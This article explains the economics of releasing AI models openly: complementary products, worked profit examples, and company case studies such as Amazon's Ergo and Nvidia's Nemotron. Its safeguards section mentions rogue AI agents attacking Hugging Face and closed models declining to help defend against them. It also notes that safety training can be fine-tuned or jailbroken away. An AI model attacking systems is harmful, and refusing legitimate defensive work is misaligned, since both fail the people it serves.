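# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics in open-source AI: how releasing a model openly can win market share for services built on top of it

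## What it means to release a model openly and sell services around it

Some developers of artificial intelligence models let anyone download them, usually for free. Others keep their models on their own computers and sell access. A developer that gives a model away can still earn money by running it for customers who would rather not run it themselves, adapting it to their needs, or selling the cloud capacity and chips it needs. Downloadable models have spread fast. At Vercel, a company that passes software makers' requests on to many different models, their share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

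The worry is that free models reduce every developer's profit margins, developers under pressure spend less on testing and safeguards, and safety standards then fall across the industry, even at companies that never release a model openly. This is usually called a race to the bottom. Whether it happens depends partly on economics and partly on exactly what people receive when they download a model.

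### One request, there and back

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights until it predicts the text well. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model and change it. Running the model to get an answer is called inference.

Suppose an online shoe shop puts a support assistant on its website, and a customer types that her boots arrived in the wrong size. The shop is a deployer, a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Its software adds further text to her message (the returns policy, her order record, an instruction to be polite) and sends it all over the internet to a host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. The host's software splits the text into perhaps 1,500 tokens, units of roughly a short word.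 The host's chips use those tokens and the model's weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The reply, perhaps 200 tokens long, goes back to the shop's software, which shows it to the customer or issues a returns label.

The host charges by the token. At made-up prices of $1 per million tokens in and $4 per million tokens out, this exchange costs the shop about 0.23 cents, and a million like it cost $2,300. The host need not have made the model, and the customer cannot tell who did. Any company with the weights, suitable chips and a licence that permits it can answer the shop's requests, so several hosts may compete to sell the same model.

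If the answers are clumsy, the shop can pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on, for instance, a few thousand of its own past conversations. Fine-tuning slightly changes the weights, and therefore the model's behaviour, and takes far less computing than the original training.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is available only as a service. The customer sends text and gets text back, but never has the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Gillin points out that such models do not necessarily come with their training data, source code or training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use.

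Calling a model "open source" is a stronger claim. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many well-known "open" models do not meet this definition. When volunteers tested models against it, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-2 did not, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

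Some people find even this definition too lax, because it lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share. Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would shut out fields such as medicine and leave open-source AI in a tiny niche.

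This dispute matters little for the economics. To run a model, alter it and sell access to it, a company needs the weights and a licence. It needs the code and data only if it wants to rebuild the model or trace the source of a bias. The definition of "open source" also contains no safety requirements, so the label doesn't indicate that a model is safe. The Open Source Initiative treats responsible development as a separate issue.

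### What a download moves to the user

Models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, likens them to television shows and books in this respect, and puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million. Offering a model as a free download doesn't recover the training cost, so the developer has to recover it elsewhere or find somebody willing to bear the loss.

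Releasing a model openly shifts the cost of inference to whoever runs it. They need chips, electricity and staff to keep the model running around the clock, and rented chips cost the same whether or not requests arrive. A small model may run on a single office machine, but the biggest models won't. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, and *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a 2026 survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, rates it as impractical to run locally. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. For most companies, the sensible way to use such a model is to pay a host to run it, so the free model creates demand for a paid service.

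A shop with the weights also decides for itself which version to run, how long to keep it and how to fine-tune it, whereas the developer of a closed model controls these things. The shop can keep customer data on its own machines, which NTIA thinks may matter particularly to healthcare and education providers, and no supplier can cut it off for becoming a competitor. In exchange, companies that release weights generally do not get the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. If they also host the model, they get this data only from their own customers. They cannot see how everyone else uses the model, including any abuse.

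### Built-in safeguards, service safeguards and recall

Built-in safeguards are safety behaviour that the developer trains into the weights. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the model refuses because training has made a refusal the most likely continuation. Anyone who copies the file also gets this behaviour. Service safeguards are filters, monitoring and account bans that the host runs on its own computers, around the model. In the shoe shop's exchange, filters could check the text before it reached the model and the reply before it was sent. These safeguards are not in the file, so another host that downloads the model may or may not build its own filters, and a person running the model at home faces none.

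A model's built-in safeguards are released with it, but they do not hold well against someone who has the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that a user can fine-tune them away with minimal cost and effort, or bypass them with jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to defeat a refusal. Users can also weaken them by accident. The paper cites research in which well-meaning people damaged a model's safety behaviour while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and warns that standard tests often miss the damage.

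(Safeguards have costs of their own. When rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the company asked leading closed models for help with its defence. According to RedMonk, those models' safeguards made them decline, and Hugging Face fell back on GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.)

A release also cannot be undone. If a developer discovers that its closed model is good at something dangerous, it can add a filter, swap the model or switch it off for every customer the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and take down its own download page, but it cannot reach the copies other people have already downloaded. A licence can forbid bad uses, but enforcement is often weak. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited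 this.

A developer has to do nearly all of its own safety work on an open model before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues describe how the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models steers open-weight developers towards safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. Weeks of testing at that stage delay the release, which is awkward for a company worried about its rivals.

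### What "race to the bottom" means

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its standard because the others do, and all of them end up with a lower standard than they would have chosen together. The term doesn't cover a company that cuts corners out of carelessness, because its competitors didn't cause the lapse, or companies that agree, on reflection, that an old rule was pointless, because they chose the lower standard together.

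Suppose two developers each choose between thorough and skimpy testing. If both are thorough, each earns 3. If both skimp, each earns 2, because neither gains customers over the other and accidents wipe out the savings. If only one skimps, it earns 4 and the thorough one earns 1. Each developer earns 1 more by skimping, whatever the other does, so both skimp and earn 2 when they could have earned 3. But this result depends on the numbers. If customers punished a lone skimper so that it earned 2.5 rather than 4, two thorough developers would have no reason to change.

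The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American company law. A US company can take its charter from any state, wherever it does business. That state collects fees, and its law governs dealings between the company's managers and shareholders. In 1933, dissenting in a U.S. Supreme Court case about Florida's tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis described a race among states "not of diligence but of laxity." After New Jersey loosened its rules in the late nineteenth century, he wrote, companies left New York for New Jersey. New York dropped its cap on company capital in 1890. In 1892 it gave General Electric a special charter on the New Jersey model for fear of losing the company, and it revised its general law later that year and again in 1901.

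In 1974 the law professor William Cary made the same charge against Delaware, by then the favourite home of large companies. Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, so competition should push states towards laws that serve shareholders, a race to the top. The dispute remains unsettled. *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan, 2023) rejects the extreme version of either view and finds the evidence "almost necessarily inconclusive". Share prices tend to rise by about 1% when a company announces that it is changing states, which seems to support Winter, but shareholders have to approve such moves, so the harmful ones may never come to a vote. Kahan and his co-author Ehud Kamar doubt that most states compete at all, and think only Delaware makes a serious effort. Companies do still change states. In 2026 Dell's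 shareholders voted to leave Delaware for Texas, as reported in Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*.

The charter dispute is a warning for anyone applying the phrase "race to the bottom" to AI. Brandeis had good evidence that states were changing their laws in response to one another, but later scholars could not tell from that evidence whether the laws were getting worse, or for whom.

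Price competition and the race to release first are both easy to confuse with a race to the bottom. If a host cuts its price from $4 to $1 per million tokens because it has found a more efficient way to run its chips, customers gain and no standard has fallen. The cut becomes part of a race to the bottom only if the host funds it by, say, dropping its abuse monitoring, and rivals then drop theirs to keep up. A race to release first can shorten testing, but developers may hurry to win it even when every rival tests thoroughly. A race to the bottom can also be slow, with companies trimming their safeguards year after year because a competitor has done the same.

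### The claim in five steps

The argument that open releases lead to lower safety standards is a chain, and each link can break separately.

1. **Release brings adoption.** Companies build on the model because the weights are free to download. This fails if the model is too weak, too large to run or awkwardly licensed.
2. **Adoption brings service revenue.** Users pay the developer for hosting, adaptation or cloud capacity. This fails if other hosts take the business. Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud division, was blunt about the economics, in a remark that RedMonk quotes: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."
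3. **Rivals respond.** They cut prices, release weights of their own or bring out new models sooner. This fails if their customers have work that the free model cannot do.
4. **Safety work becomes a competitive cost.** Testing and safeguards start to look like money and time that a rival is not spending. This fails if they are cheap next to training, or if customers will pay for them.
5. **Standards fall across the industry.** Developers test less, protect less or release on looser conditions, and others follow. This fails if the cuts stay confined to a few companies, or if law or the fear of lawsuits puts a floor under everyone.

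An argument with five plausible steps can still be doubtful. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time.

The steps in this chain depend on each other less than the numbering suggests, though. An open release can hurt rivals even if its developer earns nothing from services, because somebody else may be covering the loss. RedMonk names venture investors and the Chinese state, which has an $8 billion AI investment fund, among those who help to pay for open-weight models. Safety standards can also fall without an open release, for instance because closed developers are hurrying to beat one another. Proving the claim would therefore require evidence that developers lowered their standards because a competitor had released its weights, not just evidence that standards fell.

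## Why giving a model away can raise sales of something else

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. If flights to Miami become cheaper, more people go there and the hotels can charge more, so hotel owners would benefit if flights were free. A company that rents out computers for running AI models has the same interest in free models.

### "Commoditize your complement"

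The Miami example comes from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer and software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky on his blog, Joel on Software, which made the argument famous. Spolsky wanted to explain why large companies with shareholders to satisfy were paying programmers to write free software. He answered that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A product becomes a commodity when so many competitors sell interchangeable versions that its price falls to little more than cost. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting company. Businesses that install software need consultants, so IBM paid for the development of free software and sold more consulting.

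The strategy can fail if the product a company still charges for sells poorly or becomes easy to replace. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell the software that runs websites, but that software sold poorly, and the company that later bought Netscape dropped it. Sun had good reason to sponsor free software because it sold computers, but it also made those computers easier to replace by promoting Java, a system that let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. Spolsky asked what Sun would have left to sell once both hardware and software were cheap. In *Laws of Tech*, a later essay, the writer Gwern Branwen restates the pattern so that it requires a company to dominate one layer of a technology while encouraging fierce competition in the layers next to it.

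Giving a product away doesn't make it a commodity. Sun's free office software struggled against Microsoft Office because switching took users time and effort. Models are probably easier to swap. A shoe shop that uses a model to handle returns can quickly switch to another, although it should first check that the new one handles them as well.

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole had already circulated a more careful version of the argument in 2000, which they published two years later as *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*. They compared releasing code to giving away a razor to sell blades, which makes money if the extra profit on the blades exceeds the profit lost on the razor. The incentive is therefore strongest for a company whose product would earn little anyway because it is too small or too far behind the leader.

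### When opening a model pays

For a developer with a finished model, Lerner and Tirole's test becomes:

**s × Qo × mo + C > Qc × mc**

The right-hand side is the profit from keeping the model closed. Qc is the number of tokens the developer would sell, and mc is its margin on each, the price minus the cost of running the model. The left-hand side is the profit from opening the model. Qo is the number of tokens customers would buy from all hosts, s is the developer's share of those tokens, and mo is its margin on each. C is the extra profit on complements such as cloud capacity, chips or fine-tuning. Qo is normally larger than Qc because a cheaper model attracts more use, and mo is smaller than mc because other hosts can sell the same model. Neither side includes the cost of training, since the developer has already spent it.

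Suppose a market leader keeps its model closed and sells 10 trillion tokens a year at a margin of $8 per million, which earns it $80 million. A laggard sells 1 trillion at the same margin and earns $8 million. If either of them opened its model, customers would run 60 trillion tokens on it, but competition among hosts would cut the margin to $1 per million. All the hosts together would then earn $60 million. With C at zero, the result depends on how much of the hosting the developer keeps:

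| Share of hosting kept (s) | Profit if open | Laggard's gain or loss | Leader's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6m | −$2m | −$74m |
| 20% | $12m | +$4m | −$68m |
| 50% | $30m | +$22m | −$50m |
| 100% | $60m | +$52m | −$20m |

The laggard gains from a release if it keeps more than 13.3% of the hosting (8 divided by 60). The leader loses even if it keeps all of the hosting. The leader would need $68 million of extra profit from complements to justify a release if it kept a fifth of the hosting, while a laggard that kept none would need only $8 million.

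The leader's better model would probably attract more than the 60 trillion tokens assumed in this example. But at a $1 margin and with a fifth of the hosting, the leader would need 400 trillion to match the profit from keeping the model closed.

The example also assumes that competitors don't change what they offer. Suppose another company releases a free model about as good as the leader's, and the leader's closed sales fall to 2 trillion tokens at a margin of $3 per million. The leader would then earn $6 million by staying closed, and would earn more by opening its model if it could keep more than 10% of the hosting. So one open release can make the next more attractive, even to a company that previously earned more by staying closed.

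C is easy to overestimate because it includes only *extra* profit. If a chip maker earns 50 cents for every million tokens customers run on its chips, whichever host they use, it earns $30 million on the 60 trillion tokens. But if 45 trillion of them moved over from other models that already ran on its chips, the release added only 15 trillion, worth $7.5 million. Outsiders can see a company's total sales but have to guess how much lower they would have been without the free model.

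### Amazon's Ergo

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and other long tasks done with little supervision. Amazon resembles the laggard in the example. Peter DeSantis, who runs its work on models and chips, acknowledged that a year had passed since its last Nova model and that customers had been asking awkward questions, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks in an in-house programming test, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. Ergo beat the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on that test, but Kimi was ahead on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's announcement. Given these results, Amazon probably gave up little by releasing Ergo openly.

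Amazon runs Ergo for customers on Bedrock, its service for renting models, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. A million exchanges like the shoe shop's would cost $2,100. Like Kimi K3, Ergo is too big for most companies to run themselves. According to *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, even the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's latest data-centre chips, depending on the type.

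Amazon has two ways to get customers to choose it as their host, and one is its own chips. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR, a system built for inference. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on the ordinary Trainium3 chip and up to 2,200 on the new system, though Amazon offers the faster version only as a limited preview and hasn't announced its price. The Rundown AI points out that these speeds depend on Amazon's own setup, so anyone running Ergo elsewhere would need to measure its speed themselves.

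The other is the licence, which lets anyone run, alter and redistribute Ergo for free. But a company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. According to KIberblick, the threshold counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large company that sells a little Ergo hosting on the side also needs an agreement. A shop that uses the model in its own support assistant doesn't need one. Amazon can therefore keep s high through the licence as well as by being fast.

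Amazon's executives give different reasons. DeSantis said that customers wanted a competitive open model from an American supplier because they worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Matt Wood, the cloud division's chief AI officer, also described a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted US company. Fried (2026), the reporter who interviewed Wood, inferred in *Amazon takes aim at giants in bet on cheaper AI* that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it. That inference is hard to dispute, but the executives' reasons may be true as well, since a product that customers are asking for also brings them to Bedrock.

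It is less clear how much Amazon gains. Bedrock already offered more than 100 open-weight models before Ergo (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*), and it sells Anthropic's models too. A customer who switches from Kimi to Ergo on Bedrock was already paying Amazon, so the switch helps Amazon only if Ergo is more profitable to run. A customer who switches from Opus 5.5 will pay about a tenth as much per task, by Amazon's own figures. Amazon clearly gains from customers who would otherwise have used another cloud, but nobody yet knows how many there are.

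(Garman's remark that he wouldn't give away a model he had spent billions on looks odd beside Ergo, which came from his own company. But it is a fair description of the choice facing a developer with nothing else to sell.)

Millward reports that Amazon holds users who download Ergo responsible for testing their own versions and adding safeguards. The licence forbids deliberately bypassing the model's built-in safeguards, but KIberblick found that altered versions without them were circulating on Hugging Face the day after the release.

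### Nvidia's Nemotron

Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, and more than 500 technical staff work on its Nemotron family of open models, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Its share of the hosting market matters much less to Nvidia than to Amazon, because other hosts are its customers. Nvidia would like as many hosts as possible to compete and buy its chips, including the large ones that Amazon's licence deters. In its results for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, Nvidia advertised that four hosts (Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI) had cut costs by up to ten times by running open models on its Blackwell chips.

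Nvidia publicly argues for open models on grounds of national competitiveness. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of technology companies calling for American open-weight models. In a letter, they wrote that the country needed an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector". Fortune (2026), which reported on the letter, added that open models could increase chip sales by spreading AI around the world. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* attributes a further motive to Nvidia, keeping developers tied to its hardware while Chinese open models gain ground.

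The same article reports that Nvidia will spend $26 billion on open models over five years, citing a filing with the US financial regulator and confirmation from executives. That figure may be too high, because *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, from AI Productivity, reports that the filings list $26 billion of agreements to rent cloud computing through 2031, for research and for Nvidia's own cloud service. If so, only part of the money is for open models, though it would not include the salaries of the people who build them.

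Nvidia could easily justify even the full $26 billion, which comes to $5.2 billion a year. It took in $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, or about $385 billion a year at that rate. According to its accounts for the quarter to October 2025, it kept about 73 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. At that margin, the programme would pay for itself if it raised annual sales by roughly $7 billion, or less than 2%.

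It is much harder to tell whether free models add those sales. Nvidia's share of the market for inference chips was 74% in 2026, up from 66% a year earlier, according to a report cited by The Daily Upside. If a free model only takes work from a closed one, most of that work was probably already running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gains when cheaper models lead people to use more AI overall, or when they keep work from moving to competing chips such as Amazon's Trainium. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

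### Alibaba and Thinking Machines

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, also runs China's largest cloud business. It has released most of its Qwen models openly since 2023, but has kept some of the largest closed. The company and analysts agree that it releases models openly to sell more cloud computing. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said publicly that open models lead people to build more AI applications, which need cloud computing. In February 2025 the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so it has a lot of capacity to fill.

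Alibaba can lose Qwen users to other cloud providers because many Qwen models carry a permissive licence that lets any host sell them. A Chinese company that adopts Qwen may well rent its computers from Alibaba, but an American start-up that runs Qwen on Amazon's cloud pays Alibaba nothing. Outside China, Alibaba's gain has to come mostly from reputation and from the minority of customers who choose its cloud.

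Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells fine-tuning. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a paid service that began with open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. The customer decides what data to use and how to train, Thinking Machines supplies and manages the chips, and the customer can download the result. The company's stated aim was to let more people do research on advanced models and adapt them to their own needs. It also has a commercial interest in open releases, because each good open-weight model is another one it can charge customers to fine-tune.

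A company that sells fine-tuning makes money from releasing its own model when customers pay to fine-tune it. It doesn't matter much if they later run the finished model at another host, because they have already paid for the training. But fine-tuning takes far less computing than inference on a popular model, so many customers would have to train often before the revenue matched that of a successful hosting business.

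### Meta's original case for Llama

Meta did not sell cloud services or chips when it began releasing its Llama models in 2023. It made its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. In a July 2024 letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. In the formula, Qc × mc was close to zero, so almost any benefit would have justified the release.

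Zuckerberg named two benefits. The first was independence from competitors, because Apple's rules for phone apps had limited what Meta could build and he didn't want the same to happen with AI. The second was that outsiders would improve the tools around Llama and make them cheaper. His precedent was Meta's data-centre equipment. Meta had published the designs, suppliers had adopted them, and by his account the company had saved billions.

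Many analysts thought Meta also wanted free models to hold down the prices of OpenAI and Google, which competed with it for users and staff. Zuckerberg didn't give this as his aim, but it would have followed from his intention to keep any company from charging Meta much for AI, because the same conditions would keep prices low for other customers.

His argument had a gap, because Meta would gain independence by training its own model whether or not it released the model. Only the outside improvements depended on the release, and their value was hard to measure. That made the open-release policy easy to drop, and Meta kept later flagship models closed, at least for a time.

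### Reputation, recruits and weaker rivals

Some developers release models without an obvious complement to sell. Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers write free software because good public code shows employers and investors what they can do. A good public model does the same for a company. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned a company respect and attracted talent. A researcher who can publish her work may accept a job she would refuse at a secretive company.

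Releasing a model openly may also help a company attract investors. The French start-up Mistral raised €385 million in December 2023, within days of releasing its open-weight model Mixtral and before it had much revenue. The release was probably good publicity, but investors were also putting large sums into closed developers at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the money it brought in. Investors provide such funding in expectation of later profits, and stop if those profits don't arrive.

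A company that releases a model openly benefits from outside improvements in fewer ways than it would with ordinary software. It could copy a stranger's fix for a free program into the next version, but it can't simply copy a stranger's fine-tuned weights into its next model. It does benefit from better software for running models, which volunteers and other companies maintain. Adding support for a new model to this software takes time. According to KIberblick, the day after Ergo's release, one popular program for running models on servers supported it only in a preview version, and another, common on home computers, did not support it at all.

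A laggard may also release a free model to damage a competitor. In the worked example, a free model that forced the leader to halve its $8 margin would cost the leader $40 million a year, even if it kept every customer. The laggard receives none of that money. It gains only if it buys AI itself, as Meta might otherwise have had to, or if the leader must then cut its research and loses its advantage. The other laggards would get the same benefit for free, so each has an incentive to let someone else pay for the attack. Harming the leaders would be awkward for Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models. Outsiders suggest this motive most readily, but companies almost never admit to it, which makes it very hard to test.

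### Have training costs outgrown the returns?

One objection is that this worked only while models were cheap to train. In the example, all the hosting of a free model earns $60 million a year. At that rate, a developer that kept every customer would need 20 months to recover the $100 million that NTIA gives as the cost of GPT-4, and a better model would probably have replaced its own by then. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At a margin of $1 per million tokens, a developer would have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens itself to recover $1 billion.

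The objection is strong for a company that depends on income from hosting its own model. The condition for releasing a model openly leaves out the cost of training it, so a lagging company can be right to release a model even if training it was a mistake. That company will struggle to find anyone to fund its next model.

But companies that follow the leaders can often spend much less. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries and earlier research and experiments, so the full cost was much higher, though still far below $1 billion. Other companies would train a model whether or not they released it. Meta wanted AI for its own apps, and Amazon tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, which suggests that it has internal uses for the model. For such a company, the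 gains from a release have to cover only the small cost of releasing the model and any sales lost as a result.

The objection is weakest against companies with very large sales of a complementary product. A billion-dollar training run would ruin most start-ups, but Nvidia takes in that much revenue in about a day. As training costs rise, open releases may therefore come increasingly from chip makers, cloud companies and developers backed by governments or patient investors. A closed developer that depends on model sales can't expect to outlast these competitors, because they don't need to make money from their models.

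## How open to make a model and what to charge

A developer can open a model by degrees, and it also decides what to charge for the service it sells alongside the model. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, place the degrees of openness on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, nobody outside the company can use the model. Hosted products such as chat websites are more open, followed by APIs (interfaces through which customers' software sends requests), APIs that also allow fine-tuning, and then open-weight models. At 1, the developer publishes the weights, code and data and puts no restrictions on their use.

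Economists study such choices as games, in which each player chooses what benefits it most and foresees how the others will respond. One useful game is about keeping a customer who will soon have an alternative. Another, by Qiu and colleagues, is about which developers will open their models at all and what a regulator can do about it.

### How customers become tied to a model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) describes one deployer over two periods. Suppose the deployer is the shoe shop and each period is a year. In the first year, only one developer, the incumbent, has a suitable model. In the second, an entrant offers an equally capable one, and the shop chooses between them.

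The shop has to write instructions for its support assistant, connect the order records, perhaps fine-tune the model, and test the result. The computing can cost little compared with the labor. Xu and colleagues cite a project on choosing news headlines in which a two-hour fine-tuning run used about $3 of chip time but took a lot of engineering.

As the shop's staff use the model, they learn where it goes wrong and how to correct it. This experience makes the same model cheaper to adapt next year, but in the basic game it doesn't help with any other model. The incumbent's published weights, tools and guides also make adaptation cheaper, but some of them help with the entrant's model too. For example, DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the same fine-tuning software supports both.

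The incumbent chooses its fee per use, w, and its first-year openness, η. The shop earns r per use and chooses its effort, Q1. Use rises in step with the assistant's quality, and quality with effort, so Q1 measures all three. Adapting the model costs the shop Q1² / (1 + η), multiplied by a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 1 in their main example. The shop's first-year profit is therefore:

**(r − w) × Q1 − Q1² / (1 + η)**

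The company developing the assistant earns most when Q1 = (1 + η)(r − w) / 2, so it works harder on the assistant if the fee is lower or the model is more open.

In the second year both developers open their models as far as possible, to a maximum M, because the game has no third year in which a rival could benefit. Both also charge the low fee. If the shop now puts in effort Q2, its adaptation cost depends on whose model it uses:

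**Incumbent's model: Q2² / [(1 + k × Q1)(1 + M)]**

**Entrant's model: Q2² / [(1 + η)(1 + M)]**

Here k, the strength of learning, is how much each unit of first-year use reduces the cost of continuing with the same model. The shop stays if k × Q1, the saving from its private experience, is at least as large as η, the saving it would get from using the incumbent's public resources with the entrant's model. More openness raises k × Q1, because it leads to more use and therefore more experience, but it raises η faster within the range that Xu and colleagues study. So for any given fee, the incumbent can keep the shop only up to a certain level of openness.

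### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

In the main example, r is 5, M is 1.5, and the incumbent can charge either 2.5 or 0.5 per use in the first year. Only three plans are worth considering.

Under Harvest, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the shop will leave. The shop chooses an effort of 3.125, so the incumbent earns 2.5 × 3.125, or 7.81, and nothing in the second year. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the shop. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee in the first year. The shop then uses the model more and gains more experience, so the incumbent can open the model further without losing it. The incumbent's total profit over the two years, calculated from the paper's formulas, depends on k:

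| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | **9.49** | 1.41 |

At k = 0.10, the incumbent could keep the shop only by restricting its model so much that first-year use would collapse. At k = 0.20, keeping the shop is barely worthwhile. The incumbent cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.33, and the shop cuts its first-year effort from 3.13 to 1.67. First-year income falls to 4.17, but the second year brings in 3.75. At k = 0.26, each first-year use creates so much experience that the incumbent gains by charging almost nothing for it. The incumbent earns only 2.71 in the first year, then 6.78 in the second.

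Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. It stays at 1.5 until k reaches 0.192, where the incumbent switches to Defend and openness drops to 0.32. It then rises slowly to 0.42 as stronger learning makes the shop easier to keep. At k = 0.237 the incumbent switches to Dominate and openness jumps to 1.14, then approaches 1.5 again as k nears 0.267. Beyond that point the incumbent could keep the shop even with a fully open model, and the analysis stops. With other fees or costs, one or two of the three plans may never be best.

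So a developer that releases a model generously may expect to lose its customers or may be confident of keeping them. The fee it charges would help distinguish the two cases, but Xu and colleagues warn that differences in quality or marketing could produce the same patterns.

### The openness trap

Suppose a law forces the incumbent to open its model fully. An incumbent that already chose Harvest changes nothing. One that chose Defend keeps its high fee but has to offer a more open model, which helps the shop in both years. This raises total welfare, which is the sum of both developers' profits, the shop's profit and the benefit to users.

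A developer that chose Dominate responds by raising its price, because it had charged little to keep the shop and will lose the shop anyway under full openness. At k = 0.26 its first-year fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the shop's effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13 even though the model is now more open. Second-year effort rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the shop moves to an entrant's model that has become easier to adapt. But the first-year loss is larger, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

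The trap arises only under fairly special conditions. In the main example, k must be between about 0.257 and 0.267, and the shop's experience must be almost worthless with another model. When Xu and colleagues let some experience carry over, the trap disappeared once the carry-over coefficient passed 0.0048, less than a fiftieth of k when k is 0.26. A real shop would probably exceed that easily, since its test questions and its file of awkward complaints are useful with any model. The result also depends on running costs. In a variant with a slightly lower high fee, also at k = 0.26, the mandate reduced welfare when the shop paid only the fee, but increased it when each use cost a further 0.25, a twentieth of the shop's revenue.

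Nobody has measured k. Xu and colleagues propose randomly giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing their costs of adapting that model and another to the same standard. For now the evidence is indirect. They cite a survey of 100 chief information officers, some of whom said their investment in prompts, guardrails and automated workflows had made switching harder. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers substantial switching costs because users keep paying several times the price of open models for closed ones. This evidence is weaker, since those users may just think the closed models are better.

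The trap is therefore a poor reason to reject a disclosure rule, though it is a reason to watch prices after one takes effect. It applies only to information that competitors can use. The EU and California require documentation rather than full openness, and documents that only a regulator sees may not help the entrant at all.

### Subsidies and mergers

A subsidy for using AI can backfire in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the low fee is 0.8 and the government pays the shop 0.5 for each use. The subsidy makes the shop use the model more at any given fee, and extra use is worth more to a developer that charges 2.5 than to one that charges 0.8. For k between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy therefore makes the incumbent switch from Dominate to Defend. The shop then pays 2.0 per use after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it. At k = 0.185, openness also falls from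 0.64 to 0.38, and welfare drops by about 11% before counting government spending.

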